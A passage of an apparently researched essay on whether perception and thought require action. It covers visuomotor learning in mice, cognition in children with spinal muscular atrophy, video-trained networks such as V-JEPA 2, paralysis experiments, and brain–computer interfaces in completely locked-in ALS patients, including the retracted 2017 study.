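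Other responses were similar in both groups, including the visual cortex's responses to the start of a run and to the start of movement in the scene. One class of inhibitory neurons, which the team thinks carries the visual half of the subtraction, also responded to freezes in both groups. The visual and motor signals had apparently developed separately, but the uncoupled mice lacked the balance between them. In the coupled mice, neurons excited by running tended to be inhibited by the moving scene, a pattern the uncoupled mice did not show.

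The subtraction is a simplification. A model using both running speed and the speed of the scene explained only about 6% of the variance in the neurons' activity, though this was at least twice as much as either speed explained alone.

After about a week of normal experience, the two groups responded similarly to the freezes, partly because responses in the coupled mice fell. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* offers a possible reason for the fall. In the virtual corridor, mice could only go forwards or backwards, and a given running speed always produced the same visual speed. The coupled mice may therefore have overlearned an unusually simple relationship, which would make them a poor stand-in for normal mice. Other mice from both kinds of training also learned to navigate a virtual environment and to report when the scene froze.

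Other follow-ups concern how the circuit develops. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* studies mice whose visual cortex lacked a receptor that neurons use to change their connections. Mice without the receptor during their first visual experience responded more weakly both to visual stimuli and to mismatches between running and vision, and were worse at learning a visuomotor task later in life. Once mice were older, such learning did not require the receptor in visual cortex. *Functional correlates of immediate early gene expression in mouse visual cortex* separates an animal's first sight from its first experience of controlling what it sees, which normally happen together when its eyes open. Each is associated with significant changes in how the visual cortex responds, so seeing has effects separate from those of controlling what is seen.

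The uncoupled mice had learned the right model of the world they grew up in, because their running during training carried no information about how the corridor would move. An ideal Bayesian learner with the same data would not have predicted the scene from its running either, so the freeze would not have violated any prediction. These results therefore don't show that the mice failed to learn something their experience could have taught them.

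The experiment does show that a brain needs experience of its actions having effects before it can predict those effects. Such predictions are an important part of an animal's world model. But an animal can learn much else by looking, and the experiment didn't test whether the uncoupled mice knew less about objects, for example.

### Children who can hardly move

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the spinal cord nerve cells controlling muscles. In type 1, symptoms appear within six months of birth, and untreated children never sit unsupported. Many cannot speak intelligibly. If normal cognitive development required handling objects and moving around, these children should also have severe difficulties with thinking.

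They are also hard to test, since most intelligence tests require a child to talk, point or pick things up. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, adapted two tests so that the examiner did the pointing. In one, a child sees a pattern with a piece missing and chooses among six pieces to fill the gap. The examiner pointed to each piece in turn, and the child answered yes or no by moving the eyes or eyebrows or making a sound.

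The 22 children tested were between 3 and 11 years old and had a median IQ of 120, with none scoring below 100. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, could not speak and scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a scale of motor function, yet each had an IQ of 110. Thirteen also took a grammar test in which they chose the picture that matched a sentence. As a group, their comprehension was in the normal range.

The sample may make the disease's effect on cognition look milder than it is. The children were drawn from 74 patients at one hospital in Milan, and the study included only those who had a reliable way to answer yes or no, so it would have missed any who had failed to develop one. The IQ scores also came from a single kind of visual puzzle. There is little other evidence. A 2019 review by Polido, Miranda and colleagues, *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, found only nine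 studies that met its criteria. Some children also don't fit the usual picture of good cognitive ability, including the two described in *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*.

A newer study, *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026), appears to point the other way. It assessed 32 children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months, who had received the drugs or gene therapy now available. Fourteen scored below the average range for cognition. Children with better fine motor skills tended to score higher on cognition (a correlation of 0.65) and language (0.75), and this remained true after the researchers adjusted for overall motor function. Biagi and colleagues interpret the result in terms of embodied cognition, the view that handling and exploring things helps to form a child's mental representations.

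That may be right, but the correlation has other explanations. Standard tests for toddlers often require movement, as Biagi and colleagues acknowledge, so a child with weak hands can lose points on a problem she understands. The disease might affect the brain as well as the hands, or brighter children might practise more with their fingers.

Comparing the two studies makes the developmental interpretation look weaker. On the same 64-point motor scale, the treated toddlers had a median score of 51.5, while the untreated children had medians of 13 in the more severely affected group and 32 in the other. So the children who could move much more did worse cognitively for their age. The studies differed in ages, tests and patient selection, and the comparison doesn't show that movement is bad for thinking. But this result would be unlikely if limb movement were the main driver of cognitive development.

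A narrower claim is that we understand other people's actions by simulating them with our own motor system. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this claim with five people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. These participants perceived, predicted and remembered other people's hand and arm actions as well as participants with typical limbs did, although they had never been able to perform those actions. They seem to have learned how hands behave just by watching.

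But none of these people had lived without acting. The participants born without typical arms could move other parts of their bodies. The children with spinal muscular atrophy had moved their eyes since birth, and the less severely affected had moved more strongly for months before their first symptoms. They could also act through other people. If a child looks at a toy and her father responds by turning it round, she learns what is on the back. So there is strong evidence that a child doesn't have to use her limbs to develop normal intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether she must be able to act in some way. She may also have inherited part of her model of the world from ancestors that moved.

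### Networks trained on recordings

A network can be cut off from action more completely than any child. V-JEPA 2, the video network described in the first section, is a useful test because its engineers froze it before introducing any robot data, so that data could not add to the representation it had learned entirely from watching. A second network then learned the effects of a robot's movements, using that representation for its information about the scene.

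When the robot has to pick something up, it receives a picture of the desired result. The second network predicts the first network's abstract representation of the scene after each of several hundred possible movements. The planning program compares these predictions with the goal picture, then repeats the process several times with movements similar to the best ones. The robot carries out the chosen movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

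Assran and colleagues report that the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a rival system, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box, after learning from more than a million recordings of robots and then from the same collection that supplied the 62 hours. This suggests that a lot of video and a little robot data can be more useful than a lot of robot data, although Octo also differed in that it copied recorded movements instead of planning.

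But more video didn't guarantee success. Another rival, Cosmos, had learned from 20 million hours of video before it was trained on robot data, and it failed every trial of picking up and placing an object. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, so the engineers could have it search only a tenth as many possibilities.

V-JEPA 2 predicted the effects of the robot's movements only roughly. In one test, the best movement was 10 centimetres long, and the movement the network rated best was in the right direction but about half that length. The engineers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked. To move an object, the robot also needed pictures of the intermediate steps, because the network's predictions became less accurate the further ahead they went.

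What a video network has learned can also be tested without a robot. Psychologists test babies' knowledge of physics by showing them something impossible, such as an object that disappears behind a screen, and seeing whether the babies look for longer. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta ran a similar test on the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, using its prediction errors in place of looking time. On a set of simple animations called IntPhys, the network distinguished possible events from impossible ones 98% of the time. Networks trained to predict individual pixels performed much closer to chance. On IntPhys 2, a successor with more complicated scenes released later that year, most of the models tested were at chance, while people were nearly always right.

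The success on simple scenes is evidence that a network can learn, without moving any objects itself, that hidden objects continue to exist. The failures on complicated scenes are weaker evidence that a network needs to act, because better training on video might remove them. Both tests measure only whether a network notices when an event goes wrong, not whether it can predict what would happen if someone intervened.

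In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks like those in language models would learn the street map of New York from sequences of turns in taxi routes. The networks gave directions that were almost always valid, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing the networks to find detours, accuracy fell to 67%. The map that best fitted their directions included streets that don't exist, so the networks had learned to predict routes without learning the actual street layout.

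Passivity doesn't explain this, because networks trained on randomly generated routes were just as passive and learned a more accurate map. Random routes cover more of what could happen, while drivers who know the city take sensible routes, so their trips contain little information about what lies down the other streets or how to recover from a wrong turn.

### Whose action was it?

Most recordings come from agents who chose what to record. For example, in 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with what people said nearby. The network matched a word to the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It never acted, but the child had turned towards interesting things, picked them up and brought them close, and adults often talked about whatever the child was attending to. The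 child's exploration may explain how the network learned so much from so little data.

V-JEPA 2 may have benefited in the same way. Its training videos included more than 100,000 hours of tutorials, in which people demonstrate things clearly for the camera. The engineers also selected scenes from its largest source, a collection of YouTube videos, to resemble existing collections, mostly of people performing actions. In a smaller version of the network, this selection raised average scores by a modest 1.4 percentage points compared with unselected videos from the same source. The comparison doesn't measure any benefit from people choosing where to point the camera, because they had done so in the unselected videos too.

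Text is an even more extreme case, because people write down the results of their experiments and leave out most of what happened along the way. Pezzulo and colleagues therefore have a point when they contrast data that someone else selected with data that a learner gathers for itself.

When a network learns from data produced by other agents' actions, it is harder to say what a passive learner could do alone, but this doesn't show that a learner must act. If a network can learn from a child's exploration, only the child had to explore. The previous section reached the same conclusion about recorded experiments. The taxi routes also show that data from purposeful agents can be worse than random data.

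The carried kitten and the uncoupled mouse also depended on another animal's actions. The kitten saw a scene that changed as its partner walked, and the mouse saw a corridor that moved as its partner ran. Neither learned to relate vision to movement in the normal way, but unlike the robot network, they received no usable record of the movements that produced the images. Each of the network's training clips included the position of the robot's hand in every frame, so the network could learn what a movement does to the scene even though a human operator had chosen the movement.

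On this interpretation, learning to predict the results of movement requires data that pair movements with their results. An animal has almost no way to get such data about its own body except by moving, because a kitten can't be given another kitten's motor commands. The developmental claim may therefore be true of this one ability in animals but not of learners in general. However, the interpretation rests on comparing a mouse with a neural network, which differ in nearly every other respect.

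All of this evidence is about development. The carried kittens and uncoupled mice lacked a skill, but nobody thinks they had no minds until they acquired it. The children show how far intelligence can develop with very little movement, and the networks show how much of the world's structure is available in recordings. As the first section explained, a network that learned a good model from video would not refute the constitutive claim, and a network that failed to learn one would not confirm it either, because poor data might explain the failure.

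### A study that would settle the developmental question

The three-network comparison proposed in the previous section would show whether a learner gains anything from choosing its own interventions. But all three networks would learn from data that one of them had chosen, so the comparison can't show what happens when nobody chooses. Testing that would require a fourth network, trained on data from a simulated world with no agents. Random gusts would push the objects, and a motor would turn the camera at random. A log would record every push and turn, as it would for the network that learns from another's labelled actions.

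The researchers would then test every network on unfamiliar objects by having it predict what would happen if someone pushed, stacked or removed them. They would need to fix these questions in advance and include events that were rare or absent in training, because the taxi networks looked competent until someone closed a street. They would also need to repeat the experiment with ten and a hundred times as much data, to find out whether passive learners eventually catch up or stop improving at a lower level because they lack something that more watching won't supply.

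If the network with random data caught up, learning such a model would not require choices by the learner or anyone else. If it did not catch up but the network with the labelled log of another's actions did, purposeful exploration would matter, but someone else could do it for the learner. The developmental claim would gain strong support only if the network that acted for itself stayed ahead of the one with its complete log, however much data both received. Even then, the researchers would have to show that the advantage came from acting and not from training on data suited to that network's own mistakes. They could test this by having a separate program choose data to suit the passive network's mistakes.

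## Does perception change when the body does nothing?

Adults have acted all their lives, so experiments on them can't test the developmental claim. But adults can keep still and report what they see, and a few have let anaesthetists paralyse them completely while they were awake. These experiments are relevant to whether a person has to act at the time to perceive, and to Robinson and colleagues' thesis that conscious content changes only with active inference, which for them includes shifts of attention.

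### A face that disappears

If someone stares at a dot while a pattern rotates around it, a stationary object off to one side may vanish from her awareness for a while, even though its light still reaches her eyes. Psychologists call this motion-induced blindness. It is useful for studying consciousness because her experience changes without any change in the object.

In a protocol published in December 2025, Robinson and colleagues use this effect to test their thesis. The study is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of rival theories agree on experiments and register their predictions in advance. INTREPID tests active inference against two other theories. According to Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism, movement is important for consciousness but not essential. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies the quality of an experience with the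 structure of causes and effects within a physical system, such as a network of neurons. Hohwy's team at Monash University runs the experiments on active inference, and an impartial laboratory in Jena repeats them.

Each participant looks at a central dot while a pattern of crosses rotates across the screen. A photograph of a face appears nine degrees from the dot, about the width of a fist at arm's length. When she is no longer aware of the face, she presses a button, and up to a second later the dot flashes a different colour. In the active condition, the flash is her cue to look where she last saw the face. In the passive condition, she keeps her eyes on the dot, and the whole display moves until the face is at the centre of her vision. The computer bases this movement on a recorded eye movement from the active condition, so the image should cross her retina in much the same way in both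 conditions.

Experiment A measures how soon the participant becomes aware of the face again. In Experiment B, the computer removes the face once her gaze comes within a certain distance of it, and she then reports whether she saw it reappear. The distance increases on the next trial if she did, so the face disappears sooner, and decreases if she didn't. This lets the team estimate the distance at which she sees the face half the time. If looking helps her become aware of the face, she should still notice it when the computer removes it earlier. When she reports seeing a face, she also judges whether a second photograph matches it and says how sure she is.

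Robinson and colleagues aim to test 55 participants aged 18 to 45. They took this sample size from an earlier study of motion-induced blindness, which was designed to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounted for 13% of the relevant variance. Data collection was under way when the protocol appeared, and the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page listed no results at the end of November 2026.

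### What each result would mean

Active inference predicts with high confidence that the face will return sooner in the active condition of Experiment A and that people will notice it at a greater distance in Experiment B. Robinson and colleagues say that finding no difference in Experiment A, or a difference in the opposite direction, would be strong evidence against their theory.

An active advantage would be weaker evidence for active inference than no difference would be against it, because the other two theories also allow for an advantage. Neurorepresentationalism predicts either an advantage or no difference, with medium confidence, since moving can raise arousal and stimulate the visual cortex. Integrated information theory makes the same prediction with low confidence. To use invented figures, suppose active inference gives an advantage a probability of 90%, while neurorepresentationalism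 gives 50% to an advantage and 50% to no difference. An advantage would then favour active inference by only 1.8 to 1, whereas no difference would count against it by at least 5 to 1.

The passive condition also reduces active inference but doesn't eliminate it. The face ends up at the centre of the participant's vision, where she will eventually attend to it, and attending counts as covert action. A delay in seeing the face would therefore be evidence that moving the eyes helps, but it wouldn't show whether seeing requires action. People walk more slowly without shoes, for example, even though shoes aren't necessary for walking.

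Arousal makes the result harder to interpret. Making an eye movement may leave a person more alert than keeping still, so the team will record heartbeats and pupil size and adjust for any difference. But according to Robinson and colleagues, arousal in this setting is a form of mental active inference, while under the other two theories it is a separate process that affects consciousness. If the whole active advantage came from arousal, supporters of each theory could explain the result with their own theory. The team can use the recordings to separate the effects of eye movements from those of arousal, but not to determine whether arousal is a kind of action.

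The two conditions also differ in what the participant knows. She decides when her eyes move, but she can't tell exactly when the display will move. An advantage in the active condition might therefore come from being able to prepare for the face's arrival. A countdown before the display moves would help to separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of moving her eyes.

The team will discard any trial in which the participant reports the face more than a second after the flash, which could hide part of a real effect. If keeping still delays awareness, the discarded trials will tend to be the ones with the longest delays. A finding of no difference would be more convincing if it also held with a later cut-off.

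Robinson and colleagues ask readers not to judge the theories until all of INTREPID's experiments are complete. Corcoran and colleagues describe how the consortium could combine the data into a single measure of support for each theory. That is reasonable for choosing among the three theories, but the measure would only show which one predicts best. Active inference could predict best even if some changes in experience don't require action.

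### When acting makes people slower to change their minds

*Active or passive inference?* (Lageman, Fahrenfort and Slagter, 2024) compares acting and watching in a different task, and its results suggest that acting can make people less responsive to evidence. Participants had to track a hidden state that sometimes reversed without warning. In one condition, the computer chose the observations and participants inferred the state from them. In the other, participants tried to produce particular observations, which they could do only if they knew the current state. Both conditions supplied the same amount of evidence. One experiment varied how uncertain the observations were, and a second varied how changeable the environment was.

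The results, which the team presented at a conference in May 2024, indicate that acting may slow learning after a reversal by making people respond less to evidence against their current belief. This could happen if acting made the prior more precise. In the earlier sound example, if the prior's precision rose from 1 to 3 while the signal's stayed at 1, the estimate would move only a quarter of the way towards the signal instead of half. But the lower responsiveness could have other causes. Lageman and colleagues also used computational models to try to separate changes in perception and learning from biases in how people respond.

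This is compatible with the prediction for motion-induced blindness. A participant in the Monash experiment looks towards the face to find out about it, which is epistemic action. In the Amsterdam task, people acted to achieve a goal, and someone with a goal may dismiss a failure as bad luck when the situation has changed. The two studies also measure different things, since becoming aware of a face takes a fraction of a second and learning about a reversal takes several trials. But if the Amsterdam result holds up, acting doesn't always bring beliefs closer to the truth, even when people receive as much evidence as they would from watching.

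### Awake under complete paralysis

During surgery, anaesthetists often give patients neuromuscular blocking drugs, which prevent nerves from activating the muscles. These drugs stop movement much more thoroughly than an instruction to keep still does, but they do not cause unconsciousness. Someone who receives one without an anaesthetic stays awake but can't blink, move her eyes or breathe without a ventilator.

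Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2011), in *Visual experiences during paralysis*, gave such a drug to six volunteers, several of them staff of the research unit that ran the study. Electrodes detected no activity in the muscles around the eyes. When the researchers lifted the volunteers' eyelids with a soft probe, vision seemed normal to all six, apart from some blurring for one whose contact lenses had moved. Another reported that parts of the scene partly faded.

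The researchers then asked the six volunteers to try to look back and forth between two people standing to their left and right. The volunteers' eyes did not move, but four of them saw each face as clearly as if looking straight at it. This clarity was probably an illusion. When the researchers held an unfamiliar sentence in front of the last three volunteers, one could read only a few words at the centre, and another, who had not seen the faces become clearer, couldn't read any. The third was the volunteer with the displaced lens.

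In darkness, the volunteers saw a single point of light and tried to look away from it or towards where they remembered people standing. To four of them, the light seemed to move in the direction they were trying to look. Three could make it trace circles, triangles and a spiral, though one attempt at a signature came out badly because the light jerked too far.

An efference copy could explain why the light seemed to move. If the eyes had turned left, the light could have stayed at the centre of vision only by moving left too. So a brain that predicts the results of its own commands, and receives no sign that the eyes stayed still, should infer that the light moved. When the room was lit, though, only one volunteer saw the scene move. Whitham and colleagues suggest that a detailed, stationary image usually outweighs the efference copy, as a precise signal should.

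Attempts to move the limbs had less predictable effects. *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* describes a study in which Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves. They felt strong effort, "as if trying to move an object of immense weight". When they tried to bend their fingers, the fingers seemed to straighten slightly, the opposite of what a simple prediction of the intended movement would produce.

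These experiments are good evidence that perception can continue, and change, without eye movement. They also support the idea that trying to look can change what a person experiences, even if the eyes don't move and the input stays the same. They don't show that every change in experience requires an attempt, since the volunteers began to see the room when somebody else lifted their eyelids. Someone who holds that content changes only with active inference could reply that the volunteers were already waiting to see, but would need some way to check this.

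The evidence is limited because it comes from only six people, who knew that someone would ask whether the light had moved. They also described their experiences only after the researchers had sedated them and let the paralysis wear off. A 2015 study of ten volunteers from the anaesthesia profession avoided this delay. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a survey of such studies, describes how the researchers inflated a cuff on one arm to keep the drug out of it. The volunteers could then report their experiences immediately, but only because part of the body still worked.

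Brain monitors cannot reliably replace a person's own report. The same survey describes three researchers who paralysed themselves in 2003 while a monitor calculated their bispectral index, a score anaesthetists use to judge how deeply a patient is unconscious. During surgery, anaesthetists usually aim for a score of about 40 to 60. The three researchers were awake, but their scores fell to lows ranging from 9 to 64. The scores may have fallen because paralysis removed electrical signals from the muscles, which can contaminate scalp recordings.

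Whitham and colleagues' volunteers felt comfortable, alert and curious, and the researchers cite earlier work that also found planned paralysis pleasant, including a 1993 study of awake volunteers by Topulos, Lansing and Banzett. In other volunteer studies, cited in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, trying to move was distressing. Patients who wake up unexpectedly during surgery often describe horror and fear, and Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) note in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* that the experience can be traumatic even without pain. These patients had not prepared to observe anything, so their awareness can't depend on a plan to take part in an experiment. But they may well have tried to move or call out as soon as they woke, and in that sense they were still agents.

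### Whether paralysis refutes the enactive view

The philosopher Alva Noë, who defends one of the best-known theories tying perception to movement, describes perception in *Precis of Action in perception* (2006) as a skilful activity of the whole animal, not a process in the brain. Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, objects that fully paralysed people remain conscious, which they shouldn't if perceiving consists partly in moving. Aizawa relies on the 1993 study, among others, and criticises Noë for equating paralysis with quadriplegia. People with quadriplegia can usually still move their eyes, but a neuromuscular block stops those movements too.

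Noë argues that perception requires knowledge of what movement would do, whether or not the perceiver moves. In a 2007 paper that Aizawa quotes, Noë says that neither he nor the psychologist Kevin O'Regan holds that action is necessary for experience. O'Regan compares the perceiver to an explorer, who is still an explorer while resting in a tent. *Defending Noe's Enactive Theory of Perception* (Keefer, 2009) explains the idea with one of Noë's examples. A person looking at a tomato sees only the front but experiences it as round, because she has a practical grasp of how it would look if she walked around it. She would keep that grasp even if she lost the use of her legs or her eye muscles.

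This answer protects the theory from the paralysis experiments. Aizawa allows that this may be the version of the theory Noë has argued for most fully, while pointing to passages that seem to require actual movement. But Aizawa also proposes that practical knowledge is only one of the causes of perceiving, and denies that it is *part* of perceiving. Much of the argument concerns people who put on lenses that invert the scene. At first they can't make sense of what they see, although their eyes work normally. Noë says they can't apply their knowledge of how movement affects vision. Aizawa replies that they still see something, and that losing a cause of perception would explain their confusion as well as losing a part of it would.

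Keefer answers that practical knowledge may be one constituent of experience among several, so losing it would disorganise experience without ending it. This answer is coherent, but it makes the two hypotheses very hard to tell apart by experiment. Both are consistent with a person's vision becoming disorganised when her practical knowledge fails, and neither predicts that paralysis will blind someone whose knowledge is intact.

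If Noë is right, the fixed-camera system still lacks something that perception needs, because it hasn't learned how the street would look from another angle. But the network that guides V-JEPA 2's robot arm learned the effects of movement from recordings. If such knowledge is enough, it shouldn't matter whether the system made the movements itself. An enactivist could insist that the knowledge has to come from one's own actions or be a bodily skill, and Noë does deny that it consists of propositions. But this would be an additional claim, and evidence from paralysed adults can't test it because they all acquired their knowledge by moving.

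Another reply is to count covert action as action. Aizawa reports Anthony Morse's suggestion that action can be mental simulation or imagination and need not involve muscles. The volunteers who drew spirals with a point of light were certainly doing something like this. The reply keeps the claim that a perceiver must act by dropping the requirement that she move. It also faces the same difficulty as the passive condition in the Monash experiment, because nobody knows how to remove a volunteer's ability to direct attention while leaving her able to perceive and report.

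A stronger test would vary covert action while the body stays still. Researchers could occupy a paralysed volunteer's attention with a demanding listening task, change something in front of her eyes, and ask afterwards what she saw. If she often noticed large changes straight away, defenders of the thesis would have to show that she had chosen a policy before noticing them. If she noticed nothing, the thesis would gain some support, but a critic could say that she had been aware of the changes but forgot them.

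Even a perfect version of this experiment would test people whose brains had spent decades learning what movement does. Their paralysis is also short. Whitham and colleagues' volunteers did the visual tasks in the last few minutes before sedation and had recovered fully about 40 minutes later. A pianist doesn't lose her technique after an hour without playing, so it isn't surprising that these volunteers could still see and follow instructions. If thought or perception gradually fades in someone whose attempts to act never have any effect, the change could take months, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon would miss it.

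## Complete locked-in syndrome and the claim that goal-directed thought dies out

A few people live for years with the kind of paralysis the volunteers experienced briefly. Most of those studied have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, and have lost every movement they could use to communicate. In 2008, two psychologists suggested that goal-directed thinking may die out in such people because it no longer achieves anything. If that is right, even a mind that developed normally needs action to sustain this kind of thinking.

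### How ALS leads to complete locked-in syndrome

Someone with locked-in syndrome is conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually because of brainstem damage, for example from a stroke. People with the syndrome can typically communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down (Adama and Bogdan, 2025, *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG*).

ALS leads to a similar state more slowly. It destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, so people gradually lose the ability to walk, speak, swallow and breathe. *A disorder of consciousness rather than complete locked-in* (Gobert, Merida and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients usually die two or three years after their first symptoms, but that a ventilator connected through an opening in the windpipe extends average survival to seven years. About 5% of patients in Europe have this operation,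 compared with about 30% in Japan. Eye movements tend to last longest. When these also become unusable, the person has complete locked-in syndrome (CLIS).

### Thought as an unrewarded response

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will gradually stop pressing if the food no longer comes. Psychologists call this extinction. Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, asked whether goal-directed thinking is extinguished in the same way in completely paralysed people. Normally, someone who wants a drink can act to get one, which rewards the thinking that led to the drink. Someone with complete locked-in syndrome (CLIS) may go on planning to ask for a drink, but she can't act on the plan, so the thinking isn't rewarded. The hypothesis is that she will eventually stop making such plans, and then stop having goal-directed ideas at all.

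Niels Birbaumer and his colleagues later linked this to ideomotor theory, an old view that ideas come from perceiving movements and their effects. In *Ideomotor silence*, Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues (2012) discuss a similar loss of voluntary responses in rats paralysed with the drug curare, though they call their remarks speculations.

The hypothesis comes from learning theory, but it also makes sense in terms of active inference, in which agents select policies by their expected results. Suppose a woman's past experience amounts to 1,000 attempts to get help, of which 900 worked. If she weighted all her experience equally, she would still expect a 45% chance of success after another 1,000 failures. It would take 8,000 new failures in total to bring her estimate down to 10%. Once she expected trying to work no better than not trying, she would have no reason to try. A brain that gave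 more weight to recent experience would reach that point sooner, so the hypothesis needs to specify how long extinction takes. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, including Birbaumer, acknowledge in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024) that the original version did not.

Intentions can also still have some effects in CLIS. If a woman decides to recall the words of a song and they come to her, she has succeeded. Covert actions can succeed too, as when she decides to listen to the rain and hears it more clearly. These successes could reward her thinking without anyone else knowing. The argument from extinction is therefore much stronger for plans to influence the outside world than for goal-directed thought in general.

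Kübler and Birbaumer's evidence came from attempts to give paralysed people a brain–computer interface (BCI), which turns brain activity into computer commands. They combined results from 29 people with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases. Most tried to control slow shifts in the brain's electrical potential. More recent participants used rhythms from the brain areas for movement and touch, or the P300, a response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare or significant event.

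Among the 35 people, those with more severe paralysis did worse with the interfaces. Seven of them were in CLIS, and none of the seven could use an interface even to answer yes or no. When Kübler and Birbaumer left them out, they found no correlation between the degree of paralysis and performance among the other 28.

The hypothesis can explain why performance collapsed only in CLIS, since a person who can still answer with one eye still gets results. But any other change that usually accompanies the loss of the last movement would produce the same pattern. Kübler and Birbaumer put a question mark after "extinction of goal directed thinking" in their subtitle, and they left open whether someone who learned to use an interface before CLIS could keep using it afterwards.

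### The 2017 report and its retraction

*Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) seemed to refute the hypothesis. It reported yes-or-no communication with four people in CLIS. The equipment used near-infrared light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain. A computer program learned to distinguish the changes that followed questions whose answer was "yes" from those that followed questions whose answer was "no", and it reportedly classified new answers with more than 70% accuracy.

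Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, reanalysed the published data and found no significant difference between "yes" and "no" responses. The original team had averaged the readings over all questions and sessions, then judged the result's reliability by the variation between measurement channels. But channels on the same head record much the same signal, so agreement among 20 of them is only slightly better evidence than a reading from one. Spüler shuffled the "yes" and "no" labels at random ten times, which should have removed any real difference, yet the team's method gave a significant difference every time. When Spüler averaged over the channels first and used the variation between sessions instead, the difference in the original data was no longer significant. A new classifier trained on the data was right 49.4% of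 the time, which is about chance level.

The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, investigated Birbaumer and the lead author, Ujwal Chaudhary. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), its committee found that the two had not filmed all the examinations as their paper stated, had analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out a lot of data without saying so. It also found a misrepresentation in a follow-up paper from 2019. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its funding for five years and Chaudhary for three. A separate inquiry at the University of Tübingen also found misconduct by both. *PLOS Biology* retracted the original paper that December (*Retraction*, 2019).

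Birbaumer took the DFG to court, and the two sides settled in 2022. According to the DFG (2022), both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures properly and that the sanctions on Birbaumer would end in January 2023. The court made no final finding about the alleged misconduct, and each side kept its own view of the facts.

The DFG did not rule on whether people in CLIS can communicate. Spüler's reanalysis likewise indicates only that this method did not detect answers from the patients, who may still have had answers to give.

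### A man who spelled by changing the pitch of a tone

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) provides much stronger evidence that thought can continue in CLIS. The team, which again included Birbaumer, worked with a man in his thirties who had learned in 2015 that he had ALS. As his eye movements weakened, he asked for another way to communicate. He agreed to have electrodes implanted while he could still answer with his eyes, and a family judge reviewed his consent. He last used a system based on eye movements in February 2019. A month later, surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes each in the areas of his brain that control movement.

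For almost three months, the researchers could not find a consistent signal when they asked him to try to move his eyes, or to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or feet. On day 86 they began to play him a tone whose pitch rose and fell with the firing rate of selected neurons, and asked him to match it to a target tone. He could change the pitch on his first attempt and matched the target on day 98. He then answered "yes" with a high tone, typically held for half a second, and "no" with a low one. From day 106 he could spell by answering yes or no to each group of letters a synthesised voice read out, then to each letter in the group he had chosen.

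He spelled about one character a minute on average, so a short request such as "kein shirt aber socken" (no shirt, but socks) would take about 20 minutes. The team held sessions on 135 days between day 106 and day 462. On 28 of those days, he couldn't control the tone well enough to start spelling. On the other 107, he produced intelligible text 44 times. Three of the researchers judged whether the text was intelligible, allowing for spelling mistakes.

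He asked his carers to raise his head and to put gel on his eyes more often. He requested soups for his feeding tube and an album by the band Tool, and invited his four-year-old son to watch a film with him. He also suggested improvements to the software, and one day he wrote, "boys, it works so effortlessly".

The earlier retraction is a reason to examine this result closely, but the result doesn't depend on a small statistical difference. During the first three days of spelling, he correctly spelled his own name and those of his wife and son when the researchers asked him to. With 30 options for each selection, including the letters, random choices would produce a particular five-letter name about once in 24 million attempts.

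It is less certain that he was completely locked in. When the researchers later analysed the recordings of his eyes, they found small differences between "yes" and "no" answers that had been too unreliable to use. They concede that more sensitive measurements might have revealed some remaining control. That would affect the diagnosis, but the extinction hypothesis depends more on whether he could use any movement to get a result, and for several months he could not.

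Liu, Racz and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-Based Auditory BCI for Communication in a Completely Locked-In Patient*, report a second case, this one without surgery. They worked with a 58-year-old man in the months before his death in 2024. He had no reliable way to communicate, though he had no formal diagnosis of CLIS. They recorded his brain's electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and asked him to make the signal "noisy" for "yes" and "clean" for "no". He answered general questions, such as whether a year has 1,000 days, better than chance in two of the four sessions.

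He appeared to do better on questions about his own comfort, and all four of his answers to them in the last session seemed correct. But four random answers would all be right one time in 16, and nobody knew the correct answers in advance. His carer judged after each reply whether it was likely to be what he meant, so a plausible random reply could have counted as correct. The result is encouraging but much weaker than the 2022 case.

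### Other reasons why communication might fail

People in CLIS may not be alert when researchers try to communicate with them. In *Fragmentation of Slow Wave Sleep after Onset of Complete Locked-In State*, Soekadar, Born and colleagues report that deep sleep became fragmented after CLIS began. Sleep can keep some structure, though. In *Sleep analysis in a CLIS patient using soft-clustering*, Adama and Bogdan (2023) could still distinguish dreaming sleep from other stages in one patient. EEG rhythms also tend to be slower in CLIS than in healthy people and to vary more between sessions. Researchers recorded these rhythms in three men for a year or more, and they were closest to normal in the man who was only just entering CLIS and who later spelled with the implant.

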